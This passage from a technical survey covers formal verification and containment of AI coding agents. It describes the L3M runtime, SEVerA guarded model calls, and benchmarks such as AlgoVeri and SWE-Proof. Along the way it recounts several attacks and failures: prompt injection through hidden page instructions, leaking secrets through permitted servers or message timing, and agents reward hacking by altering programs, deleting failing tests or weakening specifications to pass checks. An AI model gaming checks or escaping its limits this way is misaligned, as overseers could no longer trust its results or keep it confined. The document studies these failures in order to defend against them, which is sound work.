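The score depends on the number of operators:

```
score = 1 - d/D    if Lean accepts the split and the tester finds no false lemma
score = 0          otherwise
```

Here *D* is the number of operators in the goal and *d* is approximately the number in the most complicated lemma. If *d* exceeds *D*, the score is 0. In one example, the goal has 18 operators and is to show that a program finds the only number that appears once in a list. The model splits this goal into lemmas with 7 and 8 operators, so the score is about 1 − 8/18 = 0.56. Li and colleagues also used the score as the reward when they trained the model.

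Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.3% of the AlgoVeri tasks in Lean, but it wrote only the proofs. GPT-5.2 had already written the programs, and the researchers had checked them by hand. The result therefore can't be compared directly with the rates of 7.8% to 14.3% for code and proof together. For 14 of the 77 tasks, random testing found counterexamples showing that the program didn't meet its specification, so no prover could have succeeded.

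Most of the benefit seems to come from splitting the goal rather than from the special training. On Verina, a set of 189 introductory programming tasks in Lean, Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of the programs correct when it had to write whole proofs, and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro split the goals first. The trained model proved 68.8% with 32 runs per task, but only 29.1% with a single run.

### Planning the program and the proof together

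Goedel-Code-Prover takes the code as given, but two programs that do the same job can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Consider a function that returns the largest number in a list. One version compares the first number with the largest of the rest. The proof can follow the same steps, showing that if the answer for the rest of the list is right, so is the answer for the whole list. Another version goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far. It is also correct, but its proof needs an extra lemma that covers every possible starting value, and starting values don't appear in the specification.

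An agent that writes the program first may choose a version that is hard to prove correct and discover the problem only after many failed proofs. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent plan the program and proof together. The agent compares several outlines, each containing a sketch of the program, the main invariant and the lemmas the proof needs, then writes the code and proof from the best one. If a proof step fails, the agent first tries to fix that step, and it returns to planning only if the outline itself doesn't work.

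With this method, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.1% of the AlgoVeri tasks in Lean, writing both the code and the proof. It solved 40.3% when instructed to write the program first and 39.0% with the Lean tools alone. The method also gave the best result for each of the other three models on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.5 reached 77.2% on Verina. Each task had a limit of $30 and three hours. Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

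These results are much higher than 14.3%, the best Lean rate that Zhao and colleagues found on the same 77 algorithms. Opus 4.7 reached 39.0% without special planning, so most of the difference probably comes from stronger models, better tools and larger budgets.

Choosing code because it is easy to prove correct can make a program slower. A program that checks every entry of a sorted list is easier to verify than a binary search, but takes much longer on a long list. Li and colleagues therefore told the agents what kind of algorithm each task required. The owner of a permission check may still prefer the slower version if it is fast enough.

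### Writing the specification from plain language

VeriContest suggests that GPT-5.5 writes an acceptable specification a little over half the time, but a system that tests its drafts can do better. When LeetProof drafts a specification, it also writes about ten example inputs with their correct outputs. It then uses random testing to check that the specification accepts each correct output and rejects other outputs.

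One draft specification was for a function that should return "true" if a list is a rotated version of a sorted list. The draft used "if" where it needed "if and only if": it required the list to have this property if the function returned "true", so a function that always returned "false" would have satisfied it. The tester found that the draft allowed "false" for the list 1, 2, 3, where the correct answer is "true", and the system rejected the draft. The same test could catch a specification that lets a spending guard refuse every charge.

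Feng and colleagues compared LeetProof's specifications for 188 Verina tasks with the benchmark's own. An automated prover showed that 150 were logically equivalent. The researchers read the other 38 and judged 33 to be correct or defensible, which brings the success rate to about 97%. In 16 of those cases, the fault was in Verina's reference specification.

LeetProof's 97% is higher than VeriContest's 57% because Verina's tasks are easier, LeetProof could revise its drafts, and a person decided the unclear cases. LeetProof's rate falls to 80% if only strict equivalence counts. Its random tests are also limited because they depend on examples that the same model wrote. The tests missed three specifications that were too strict in unusual cases, because none of the examples included such a case.

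### An agent that edits its own proving process

Agents can raise their success rates by changing the harness they use to write proofs. In *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification*, Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 24 hours to improve such a harness. The original version wrote a candidate, ran the verifier, and allowed one repair. It solved 14.8% of 46 hard VeriContest problems that were not used in the editing. An ordinary cycle of edits and tests raised this to 33.4%, averaged over three runs.

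Many edits in ordinary cycles treated the symptom rather than the cause. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that looks up existing lemmas before writing a proof. When a proof fails because a lemma is missing, the agent increases the number it retrieves to 20. This makes the text too long for the model, so the agent reduces the number to 15, misses the lemma again, and tries 18. The cause is that the search ranks useful lemmas too low. In a study of earlier runs in Lean, 20 of the 51 quick fixes that the researchers could evaluate lowered the success rate.

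The improved method detects repeated failures and edits that reverse each other. The agent must then form an explanation and test it before changing anything, for example by checking where the missing lemma appeared in the search results. This raised the success rate on the hard VeriContest problems to 59.2%, compared with 33.0% when the agent didn't test its explanations.

The verifier checks only what the new harness produces, as with the Lean agent that rewrites its own workflow. A bad edit therefore wastes time but doesn't make a false proof pass, as long as the agent can't alter Verus or the specification. So an owner could let an agent experiment freely with its proving methods.

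### Code from real software projects

Contest problems are short and self-contained, whereas the functions in real software often share data. Li and colleagues built a benchmark called Lean4Commit0 to test their planning method on such code. They wrote Lean specifications for the main functions of 108 open-source libraries, mostly in Python. The specification for one task, from Fabric, a tool for running commands on remote computers, requires that a stored setting can be read back and that a higher-priority setting overrides a lower-priority one. A proof has to cover the storing and reading functions together.

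Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, completing 24 of the 108 libraries (22.2%). A library has about five functions and five theorems on average, and the agent has to complete them all. An agent with an independent 75% chance of proving each of five theorems would prove all five only 24% of the time. The agents wrote new Lean versions of the functions, so even a solved task leaves the original Python or Rust code without a proof.

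SWE-Proof is closer to patching existing software. It adds proofs to the 500 Python repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each fault, the benchmark specifies the behaviour the repair should produce. The agent writes a small Python program that meets this specification, and Nagini, a verifier for Python, checks the program. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, also asked an agent to patch the project itself.

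Nagini checks only the small program, so the project's tests are the only check on the patch. Suppose a project wrongly accepts 31 April as a valid date. The agent could prove that a small date checker rejects it, then add the same check to only one of the project's two date readers, and the proof would still be valid. Cedar's developers have the same gap between a proved model and the production code, but they compare the two on millions of random inputs. SWE-Proof relies instead on each project's existing tests.

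Ma and colleagues' agent had already learned to write verified programs through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Before any training on patches, it produced a verified program for 76.1% of the held-out tasks but a patch that passed the tests for only 59.6%. So in at least 16.5% of tasks, it produced a verified program but not a patch that passed the tests.

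Further training that also rewarded working patches raised the rate of verified programs to 88.1% and of working patches to 72.5%. During this training, a second model that specialised in proofs helped the agent. Without that help, working patches went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear upward trend. Both versions of the agent had to write proofs, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing a proof leads to a better patch.

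A model that earns rewards from a verifier could learn to cheat it, and Ma and colleagues designed the scoring to prevent this. A complete proof of the original specification scores between 2 and 3, and a legitimate partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that passes only because the model weakened the specification scores between −1 and 0. One that assumes what it was supposed to prove scores −2 or less, which is worse than submitting nothing. With partial credit, the trained model wrote verified code for 93.5% of tasks on DafnyBench, a collection of ordinary Dafny programs, compared with 71.0% when it earned a reward only for complete success. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported results from the version of the model that did best on the held-out tasks.

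Larger models did well without this training. When it only had to write the small program and its proof, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 97.3% of the held-out SWE-Proof tasks and 97.6% of those in DafnyBench, compared with 12.5% on VeriContest's proof-only task. One reason for the difference is that it had up to 20 turns with the verifier, instead of the single attempt it had on VeriContest. The proofs are also easier, as Nagini could verify the reference program without any annotations in nearly half of SWE-Proof's tasks. A spending guard or permission check is probably more like these tasks than a hard contest problem, so current models may already be able to write proven patches for such components most of the time if the specification is ready.

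### Repairs that no search can find

Most of the methods above help an agent search for a solution, but a search can't succeed if the agent's permissions exclude every solution. Lu separated the effect of search from the effect of permissions by using programs so small that a computer could check every possibility. Each program is a tree of seven logic gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and gives one output. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR (true if exactly one of its two inputs is true), and all of them start as AND. The repair agent, which is an ordinary search program and not a language model, has to change the gates until the output is right for every input.

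If the agent may change all seven gates, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible programs. An agent that tried them in order needed 1,094 verifier calls on average to find the right one. When the verifier returned a counterexample after each failure, the agent could skip every later candidate that gave the wrong answer on it. This cut the average to 10.42 calls, with a maximum of 35. Both agents could repair all 2,187 programs. The saving in computing time is proportionally smaller, because the agent still has to test each candidate against the stored counterexamples.

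Lu then limited the agent to the four gates that read the inputs directly, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 possible programs and makes some repairs impossible. For example, the correct program might need to output "true" when the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true. If the first four are true and the last four are false, the output should be "true", but the top gate is still AND, so both halves of the tree would have to output "true". The second half receives only false inputs, and AND, OR and XOR all turn two false inputs into "false", so that half outputs "false" whichever lower gates the agent chooses.

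The argument doesn't depend on how the agent searches, so a more capable model would fail too. Edit permissions are therefore a useful safeguard, because they limit what even a very capable agent can change. But they can also leave an agent attempting a repair it can't make. For example, if a payment route bypasses the spending guard and the agent may edit only the guard, no new version of the guard will stop those payments. In Lu's small programs, a computer can show that no repair exists by trying all 81 options. This is rarely possible for ordinary code, so after a set number of failed patches the updater should ask a person whether the agent needs permission to change something else.

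## L3M: an agent runtime in Lean that agents extend without gaining authority

Most of the code an agent adds to its own harness will never have a specification. If an agent writes a script to collect a project's unfinished tasks, the agent's owner is unlikely to define in logic what the script must return. A checker can still limit what the script can access, whether or not the script works correctly. *L3M*, by Carson Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon, describes an agent runtime that applies such limits to every tool an agent writes for itself.

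L3M stands for "Lean + Large Language Models". Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Eisenach and colleagues wrote the harness and proved theorems about it in Lean, and agents also write their new tools in Lean.

### How a new tool can widen an agent's authority

An owner normally decides what an agent may do based on its current state. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that if the agent modifies itself, this decision can be out of date by the next tool call. A coding agent that installs a package can then do anything the package can do, although the owner approved the agent without it. Hidden instructions in a web page are especially dangerous for such an agent, because one successful trick can expand what it can do for the rest of the session.

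*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that a self-modifying agent may change what it can request but not what it is authorised to affect. Zhang's runtime enforces this by checking each operation as it happens. The agent must hold a right to the resource, the current task must allow the operation, and enough budget must remain. A person's approval can't make up for a missing right. Zhang's main tests recorded no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals (0 of 119 for each).

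L3M follows the same principle but does much of the checking before a new tool runs. Lean's type checker rejects a program that could reach parts of the outside world it hasn't declared.

### Grants, tokens and effect classes

The owner writes a grant, a record of what the agent may do, such as fetching pages from certain websites or pushing code to a particular Git server. When the agent starts, L3M creates a capability token for each permission in the grant. Like seL4's capabilities, each token carries its own scope. The network token lists the permitted hosts, and the file token lists the directories where the agent may work.

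Tools can reach the outside world only through effect classes, each of which is a short list of operations on one part of it. The class for the network has a single operation, which in simplified form is:

```
fetch : NetworkToken → Request → (Response or Error)
```

A tool without a network token can't call `fetch`, because the call is incomplete without one. It can't make its own token either, since only the module that defines the token type may construct one. A linter runs in every build and rejects attempts to get around this rule. It also rejects any direct file write or process start outside a short list of trusted modules, so a tool that writes directly to `/etc/passwd` doesn't compile.

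Suppose the grant allows only `docs.python.org`. A page on that site contains a hidden instruction to send the project's source code to another address, and the model follows it. The fetching tool compares that address with the list in its token and refuses before sending anything. The trusted code that makes the network call also checks every address.

Eisenach and colleagues assume that such attacks on the model succeed, and ask only what the hijacked model can do next. It can do anything its grant allows, which may be a lot. For example, an agent that can read a secret key and push files to a permitted server can publish the key there.

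### One self-extension from start to finish

Suppose an agent often needs a list of the unfinished work in a project. It opens every file under `src/`, looks for comments marked TODO and adds up what it finds. Each file costs model calls and fills the model's context with text it doesn't need. The agent therefore writes the steps as a Lean program, `todos.lean`, and saves it in its own programs folder. Saving the file needs no special permission. In outline, the program contains:

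```
description:  counts the TODO comments under src/
footprint:    FsReadEffects
run:          Lean code that reads each file and counts the comments
```

The footprint lists the effect classes the program uses, here only the one for reading files. When the agent next starts, the harness makes three checks.

1. **The seal.** The file must be a single expression, without tactics (small programs that construct proofs), compiler options or local recursion. The harness checks this before Lean elaborates the file, the step in which Lean works out types and fills in what the author left implicit. Elaboration can itself run code, so if Lean rejected a hostile file only afterwards, the damage might already have happened. The harness also rejects programs that depend on unsafe code, construct a token or add axioms beyond Lean's standard three. The rule about axioms excludes `sorry`, Lean's command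 for leaving out a proof.
2. **The type.** Ordinary Lean programs act on the world through a type called `IO`, which gives them access to nearly everything. A tool program instead has to work on an unspecified host about which it knows only that eleven effect classes exist. It has no way to refer to `IO`, and it can use only the classes in its footprint. If the TODO counter also fetched a web page, it would fail to type-check until the agent added `NetEffects` to the footprint.
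3. **The surface.** The footprint may contain only classes that L3M allows for programs, and L3M offers the tool to the model only if the agent's tokens cover all of them.

The TODO counter passes, and the model now has a tool called `Program_todos`. The tool runs under the agent's existing file token, so it can read only what the agent could already read. The model calls it once and reasons about the summary.

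If the agent had declared `NetEffects` without a grant of network access, the program would have passed the type check, but the tool would never have been shown to the model. If the grant had named one website, the program could have fetched pages only from that site. The owner can therefore determine the most a program could affect from its footprint and the agent's grant, without reading the code.

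None of the three checks shows that the program does what it is supposed to do. A counter that always returned 0 would pass. A counter that declared write access and deleted every TODO comment it found would also pass, because the agent was already allowed to edit those files.

Tool programs can't call a language model directly, run shell commands or start a build. They can start child agents under the same limits as the agent itself, and Eisenach and colleagues use a child agent to protect an agent that sorts bug reports from strangers. A program fetches the report and gives it to a new child agent that has no project files and no network access. The program asks the child whether the report describes a fault in the parser, and treats any reply other than "yes" or "no" as "unclear". The child can still answer wrongly, and hidden instructions in the report can hijack it, but those instructions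 can influence the main agent only through the choice among three words. This choice carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per call, as long as the timing of the reply reveals nothing further.

An agent could also try to avoid these checks by editing a file that another program executes, such as a Makefile, which lists the commands for building a project. L3M runs an ordinary Makefile only after a person approves it, and stores a hash of the approved contents. If the agent edits the file afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the approval lapses.

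### Narrower grants for child agents

If a child agent could have more authority than its parent, an agent could easily get around its grant by starting one. L3M therefore compares the grant requested for a child with the parent's on every point and refuses the request if any part is wider. For example, a parent that may fetch from two websites can create a child that may fetch from one of them. If the parent requests access to a third website for the child, L3M refuses the whole request instead of silently removing the extra site.

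Parents also lend their children part of their budget, which L3M counts in model calls. Suppose a parent has a limit of 1,000 calls and has used 200. It lends 300 to one child and 400 to another, which leaves it with 100. The theorem about budgets says:

```
children's limits + what the parent has left  ≤  parent's limit
    300 + 400     +           100             ≤      1,000
```

This rules out the fault in Zhu and Wang's opening example, where two successors each inherited the full budget. But the theorem covers only one batch of loans. Extending it to later loans and repayments would require another invariant, which Eisenach and colleagues have not yet proved.

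Eisenach and colleagues proved that every descendant's authority lies within the grant of the first agent in the tree, once each ancestor's own Git branches and mail permissions are added to that grant. They also proved that this bound fails without the additions, even for a direct child, because a child legitimately gets access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list.

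Even this version allows a descendant to have a permission that one of its ancestors lacks. A grandparent can later give a grandchild a permission that the parent lacks, because L3M checks a new grant only against the agent that issues it. The theorem also no longer applies once a person changes a grant by hand.

### What the theorems say

The theorems are about checks in the code that L3M runs, whereas Cedar's are about a separate model. The main ones are:

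| Property | What the theorem says | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | No path that a file tool accepts can climb out of the agent's directories | The theorem covers the text of the path; other code must catch symbolic links as the tool runs |
| Tokens | At start-up, L3M creates tokens only for permissions in the grant | The linter must stop code from forging tokens, which nobody has proved |
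| No self-grant | An agent cannot issue a grant to itself | The agent must have no other way to edit the record of grants |
| Self-extension adds no authority | Every definition that an accepted program names directly is on the approved side | Lean's elaborator and the trusted code behind the effect classes must work correctly |
| Undo | L3M can bring back the exact bytes that a recorded edit replaced | Git's storage must return the same bytes that it hashed |

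When a proof depends on the outside world, as with Git's storage, the theorem states that dependence as an assumption, along with observations that would show the assumption to be false. L3M also determines from each proof what the theorem depends on, so a developer can't simply declare a result to be stronger than it is.

The headline claim about self-extension is broader than the theorem behind it. The theorem covers the definitions that the program names, and L3M assumes that those definitions behave as intended. If an approved file-reading helper had a fault that let it read outside the agent's directories, a new tool could use that helper and every proof would remain valid.

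Similarly, the theorem about self-grants is of little use if the owner gives the agent `wild`, a permission that is off by default in new grants and includes a shell with no sandbox. A single command could edit the record of grants. Under the default settings, a reviewer would look at the command first, but no technical barrier would stop it.

### How undo works and which actions need review

Before a file tool writes anything, L3M saves the old contents in Git's storage. When an agent returns to an earlier point, L3M restores the files the agent has changed since then.

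The proof uses a simple model of an edit that records both the old contents and the new. Undoing the edit means applying it in reverse. If an agent has raised a timeout from 30 to 60, the undo replaces 60 with 30, and in the model it fails if someone has since changed the value to 90. The proof covers all possible file contents, whereas EvoUndo tested undo programs in a sample of simulated states. But the proof covers only one simple kind of change, and Git may eventually delete the saved contents when it clears out old data.

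L3M uses reversibility to decide which tool calls need review. Each effect class has a label for how far its effects can be undone, and a tool takes the weakest label among the classes it uses. By default, a tool call needs no review if L3M can undo its effects or if a token limits the reach of every class the tool uses. Eisenach and colleagues call such tools tame.

Editing a file in the agent's own directory is tame because L3M can restore the file. Pushing code to a server can't be undone, but it is tame because the owner has already named the permitted servers. Running a shell command can't be undone and isn't limited by a token, so it needs review. The harness won't start if a tool is declared more reversible than its effect classes allow, so mislabeling a tool can't exempt it from review.

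For some tools, a permitted destination is a questionable substitute for undo. The owner may have approved a server expecting it to receive ordinary code, but the agent can also push a password to it without anyone reviewing the call.

Review begins with a second language model, which has no tools. It reads the proposed call and the agent's reason for it, and judges whether the call is safe. It may also suggest a safer alternative, such as L3M's own search tool in place of a shell command that searches files. The agent can accept the alternative, withdraw the call or defend it. If the two models still disagree after a limited number of rounds, L3M refers the decision to a person. In unattended sessions, it rejects the call by default.

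The purpose is to ask people for permission less often. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that many people stop reading them. Eisenach and colleagues don't treat the reviewer as a security boundary, because it relies partly on an explanation from a model that may have been hijacked.

### What the proofs leave open

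L3M has no theorem about a whole session. The conclusion that an agent can't touch files outside its directories depends on the theorem about paths together with the run-time check on symbolic links, the behaviour of the file system and the rules that prevent forged tokens. Eisenach and colleagues argue that these parts work together, but they haven't proved it. They also state that no theorem shows that a patch is correct.

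L3M also has no proof that a hostile Lean file can't do harm while it loads, only an informal argument and tests. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that tactics and similar code can take any action when they run, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends comparator, a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox and checks the exported result outside it. L3M relies on rejecting dangerous syntax before elaboration. It has a theorem that an accepted file contains none of the forbidden kinds of syntax, but none that the list of forbidden kinds is complete. The version of L3M in the paper also runs on Lean 4.32.0, which predates the fixes for kernel soundness bugs in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

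Limits on authority don't keep information secret, either. If one agent may read private source code and also fetch web pages, it can hide parts of the code in its web requests. Eisenach and colleagues suggest splitting the work between two agents. One can read the code but has no network access, while the other can search the web but has never seen the code. They communicate only by mail. If everything the first agent sends is padded to a fixed total of *k* bytes, then

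```
information about the code that can leave  ≤  8k bits
```

With *k* = 200, at most 1,600 bits can leak, however many pages the second agent fetches. The bound fails if the first agent can signal in another way, such as through the timing or number of its messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit, so the owner has to set up the split and rule out those other signals.

### When the agent edits the runtime itself

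Writing a new tool doesn't change L3M's own code. But L3M's source is also a Lean program in a Git repository, and an owner can let an agent work on it. The agent would then be editing the code that limits it, including the three loading checks.

Suppose the agent rewrites the function that calculates a child's grant to make it faster. The old version kept only the websites on both the parent's list and the child's. The new one mistakenly merges the two lists. The theorem that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's is false for the new code, so its proof fails and L3M doesn't build.

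As with the spending guard, the agent could get the change accepted by weakening what it has to prove. It could even change the definition of "exceeds" to ignore websites without touching the theorem's statement. The Lean Language Reference advises people who doubt a theorem's meaning to inspect every definition it refers to. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, and must also check which assumptions each proof uses. The acceptance loop's stored specification follows the same principle. Comparator could help because it checks that the proved statements match those in a trusted file.

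Other parts of L3M have no theorem that a bad patch would break. For example, the six small C files that make the operating system calls are trusted without proof. A faulty change to one of them could remove a protection while every proof still passed. Exo, whose protected layer has no proofs, avoids this problem by keeping the agent out of that layer. An owner who lets an agent patch L3M would probably want to keep it out of the C files too.

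If an agent broke L3M's own checks with a bad patch, a second check outside the harness, such as AWS's gateway for tool calls, would still apply, but only to calls that pass through it. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a newer service that helps companies write policies for that gateway. A language model drafts the policies from a company's documents, automated reasoning finds rules that conflict, and people approve the result.

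Eisenach and colleagues describe editing the runtime as something L3M makes possible. They report no experiment in which an agent improved it.

### What the limits cost in practice

To measure how much work an agent can do under these limits, Eisenach and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent a container and an instruction and then tests the result. They chose 37 tasks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had typically finished within an hour. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task. The costs in the table are averages over successful attempts.

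| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once | Model calls | Tokens (millions) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 | 24.6 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
| L3M with a shell and review, unresolved calls approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 | 30.4 |
| L3M with a shell and review, unresolved calls rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 | 28.1 |
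| L3M with only tame tools | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 | 21.6 |
| L3M with only tame tools, no agent-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 | 24.5 |

These scores can't be compared with the public leaderboard. Terminal-Bench allows eight hours per task, and these runs stopped after 75 minutes.

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools can do about two thirds of what L3M can do with a shell, since 27.0% is about two thirds of 41.7%. But the number of successful attempts fell from 34 to 18, so the agent succeeded just over half as often without a shell.

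The benefit of agent-written programs is uncertain. The difference between 27.0% and 24.3% is one task out of 37. Five of the 18 successful attempts with tame tools used these programs, but some of those attempts might have succeeded without them. The programs are meant to save model calls, yet successful attempts took more calls when programs were available (53.3, compared with 41.5). This may only mean that the agent solved some longer tasks. Eisenach and colleagues didn't tune the prompt to encourage agents to write programs, so the test may understate their usefulness.

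Even with a shell and no review, L3M solved far fewer tasks than Claude Code and used many more tokens. Eisenach and colleagues attribute this to L3M's new, untuned harness. They note that L3M used about the same number of tokens with and without a shell, which suggests that the limits on authority don't cause its high token use. But L3M's standard shell, unlike Claude Code's, has no network access, so the limits may account for some of the difference in tasks solved.

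Review roughly doubled the number of model calls in successful attempts and had no clear effect on how many tasks the agent solved. Reviewing a shell call took about 2.6 extra model calls and typically 8.6 seconds. The reviewer approved about two thirds of shell calls immediately and about 90% eventually. The agent switched to a tame tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew the call in another 2%.

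The two models failed to agree on 2.4% of the reviewed calls. Since shell calls made up about a quarter of all tool calls, a person would have had to decide on roughly one tool call in 170, compared with about one in four if they had to approve every shell command. The safety of this reduction depends on how many harmful calls the reviewer would let through, and Eisenach and colleagues report no test of that.

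## SEVerA: agent programs whose guarantees survive retraining

L3M limits which files and servers an agent can reach, but the language model can still make bad choices within those limits. For example, a customer-service agent with a refund tool can refund an order that the shop's policy excludes. Nobody can prove that a large language model will always follow such a policy, and test results go out of date whenever someone retrains it. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu et al., 2026) instead proves properties of the program around the model. The proof assumes nothing about what the model writes, so it stays valid when the model's weights change.

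Banerjee and colleagues presented SEVerA (Self-Evolving Verified Agents) at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. A language model called the planner writes agent programs in Dafny. These programs call other models to do the task, and SEVerA can then retrain those models to do it better.

### Separating the score from the rules

Systems that write their own agents usually look for the program with the best score on a set of examples. A program can score well by breaking rules that the score doesn't measure. Banerjee and colleagues cite agents that altered a program they had to prove correct, agents that deleted failing tests instead of fixing the code, and customer-service agents that broke company policy in 68–76% of conversations. SEVerA makes such rules a condition that every acceptable program must meet:

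```
maximise    the average reward of f on the training examples
subject to  for every input x:   Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x))
```

Here *f* is the agent program, and the reward measures how well its output does the task. Φ describes the permitted inputs and Ψ what must be true of the output, like `requires` and `ensures` in the spending guard. For a refund agent, Φ could require a genuine order record, and Ψ could require the agent either to refuse or to pay a refund that the policy allows. Solving the customer's problem earns reward but isn't part of Ψ. An earlier version of the paper, by Banerjee, Xu and Singh and dated March 2026, poses essentially the same problem but minimises a loss (an error score) instead of maximising a reward.

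*f* calls models whose weights change during training. A proof for one set of weights would not apply after the next training step, so the condition has to hold for all possible weights.

### A guarded model call

SEVerA doesn't let an agent program call a model directly. The planner must wrap each call in a guard, which Banerjee and colleagues call a Formally Guarded Generative Model. A guard has its own contract, meaning a precondition and postcondition for that one call. It also has a fallback, an ordinary piece of code that meets the contract without using a model. A guarded refund call could look like this:

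```
reply(request, order):
  errors := ""
  repeat up to 5 times:
    action := model(prompt(request, order, errors))
    if allowed(order, action): return action
    errors := the conditions that the action failed
  return Refuse

allowed(order, action) =
  action is Refuse, or
  action is Refund(a) with 0 < a <= order.paid - order.refunded
                       and order.days <= 30
```

Suppose a customer wants a refund for an $80 order that arrived 45 days ago. The model outputs `Refund(80)`. The check fails because `order.days` is above 30, and the program includes the failed condition in the next prompt. The model might then output `Refund(40)`, which fails for the same reason, and finally `Refuse`, which passes. If the model outputs a refund five times, the program returns `Refuse`.

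The contract holds whatever the model does because the code can return an action in only two places. The first `return` runs only after the action has passed the check. The second returns the fallback, which Dafny has already proved meets the contract for every permitted input. The loop always ends because it stops after five attempts. Banerjee and colleagues prove this for guarded calls in general, as long as the check is exact.

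The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights or prompt, so it still holds after the model is retrained or replaced, or its instructions are rewritten. The contract also holds if hidden instructions hijack the model, although the model could then refund an eligible order whose owner never asked for a refund.

A stricter contract needs a more capable fallback. If the shop also requires the agent to grant every eligible request, `Refuse` breaks the contract for eligible orders. Dafny then rejects the guard until the planner writes a fallback that can recognise and pay those requests itself, which means the fallback can do much of the job without the model.

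### How the verifier uses the contracts

An agent program may combine several guarded calls with loops and conditions. Dafny verifies the whole program using only the contracts, without analyzing the models.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a task where the program must recover a formula from noisy data. The true formula is √(1.23*x*) for *x* ≥ 0. The user doesn't know this but knows that the answer is at least *x*^0.8 when *x* is between 0 and 1, and at least √*x* when *x* is 1 or more. The planner defines a guarded call, `boundedParam(l, u)`, in which a small neural network outputs a number that must lie between *l* and *u*. If the number is outside that range, the fallback moves it to the nearest end, so 1.7 becomes 1.5 if the range is 1 to 1.5.

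The planner's first candidate is *y* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* and *b* each between 0 and 1. Dafny can't verify it because the contracts allow *a* = *b* = 0, which makes *y* = 0 at *x* = 1, where the answer must be at least 1.

The second candidate is *y* = *a*·*x*^*d*, with *a* between 1 and 1.5 and *d* between 0.5 and 0.8. When *x* is between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so *x*^*d* ≥ *x*^0.8. When *x* is 1 or more, a larger exponent gives a larger result, so *x*^*d* ≥ √*x*. Multiplying by *a* can't make the result smaller, because *a* is at least 1. Dafny therefore accepts the program for every *a* and *d* in those ranges before any training. Training then produced *a* = 1.11 and *d* = 0.503, close to the true values of about 1.109 and 0.5.

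### Search, verification and learning

SEVerA repeats three stages, up to ten times in the experiments.

1. **Search.** The planner defines the guarded calls and writes a program that uses them. The October version treats the first half of this work as a separate stage, "ideation".
2. **Verification.** Dafny checks that every fallback meets its contract, that the program always finishes, and that the program satisfies Φ ⇒ Ψ. If a check fails, the planner gets the error and tries again.
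3. **Learning.** A training procedure adjusts the weights of the models inside the guards. SEVerA skips this stage for models whose weights it can't access.

SEVerA keeps every verified program, runs the best one on the training examples, and shows the planner where that program did badly. At the end, it returns the verified program with the highest reward, or nothing if the planner never produced one.

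The learning stage can use ordinary training methods because no choice of weights can break the proof. It rewards good task results and also outputs that pass the contract, since a model that passes more often needs the fallback less. In simplified form, the training reward for one prompt is

```
log(task reward)  +  log(λ × share of sampled outputs that pass the contract)
```

where λ is a constant that the user sets. If all five sampled outputs pass instead of one, the second term rises by log 5, or about 1.6.

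By the soundness theorem, any program *f*\* that SEVerA returns satisfies Φ(*x*) ⇒ Ψ(*x*, *f*\*(*x*)) for every input *x*. Each guarded call meets its contract for all weights, and Dafny has proved the program correct from those contracts, so the program meets its specification for all weights. Learning then changes only the weights, so the specification still holds.

The theorem assumes that the axioms given to Dafny, such as the rules about exponents in the formula example, are true. It also assumes that the library functions meet their stated contracts, always finish and have no side effects. An automatic translator converts the programs from Dafny to Python before they run, so it is also part of the trusted base.

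### Stopping an agent from changing the program it has to prove

One of SEVerA's tasks is to add the annotations that let Dafny verify an existing program. An agent can cheat at this by making the program easier to prove. Take a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* and has to end with *s* = *n*(*n*+1)/2:

```
i := 0;  s := 0;
while i < n { i := i + 1;  s := s + i; }
```

A legitimate solution adds the loop invariant that *i* ≤ *n* and *s* = *i*(*i*+1)/2. An agent can cheat by changing the first line to `i := n; s := n*(n+1)/2`, so that the loop never runs and the proof is trivial. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents got similar changes to starting values past checks that compared the programs as text.

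SEVerA instead compares the programs' syntax trees, which have a node for each assignment, loop and condition. The comparison ignores annotations such as invariants and requires everything else to match. The honest solution passes because it adds only an invariant, while the dishonest one fails because it changes the starting value of `i`. Such a comparison also has to reject any `assume` command the agent adds.

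The agent's specification requires its output to pass this comparison with the original program. If all else fails, the agent returns the original. Dafny can prove that this is always allowed, using the axiom that a program doesn't differ from itself. In one agent that SEVerA produced, the variable `best` starts as the original program, and the code replaces it only with versions that pass the comparison. Dafny can therefore prove that the agent never returns an altered program, even though Claude writes all the annotations.

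A self-patch is meant to change the code, so the comparison would have to cover the specification instead, as comparator does for Lean proofs.

### Results on the four kinds of task

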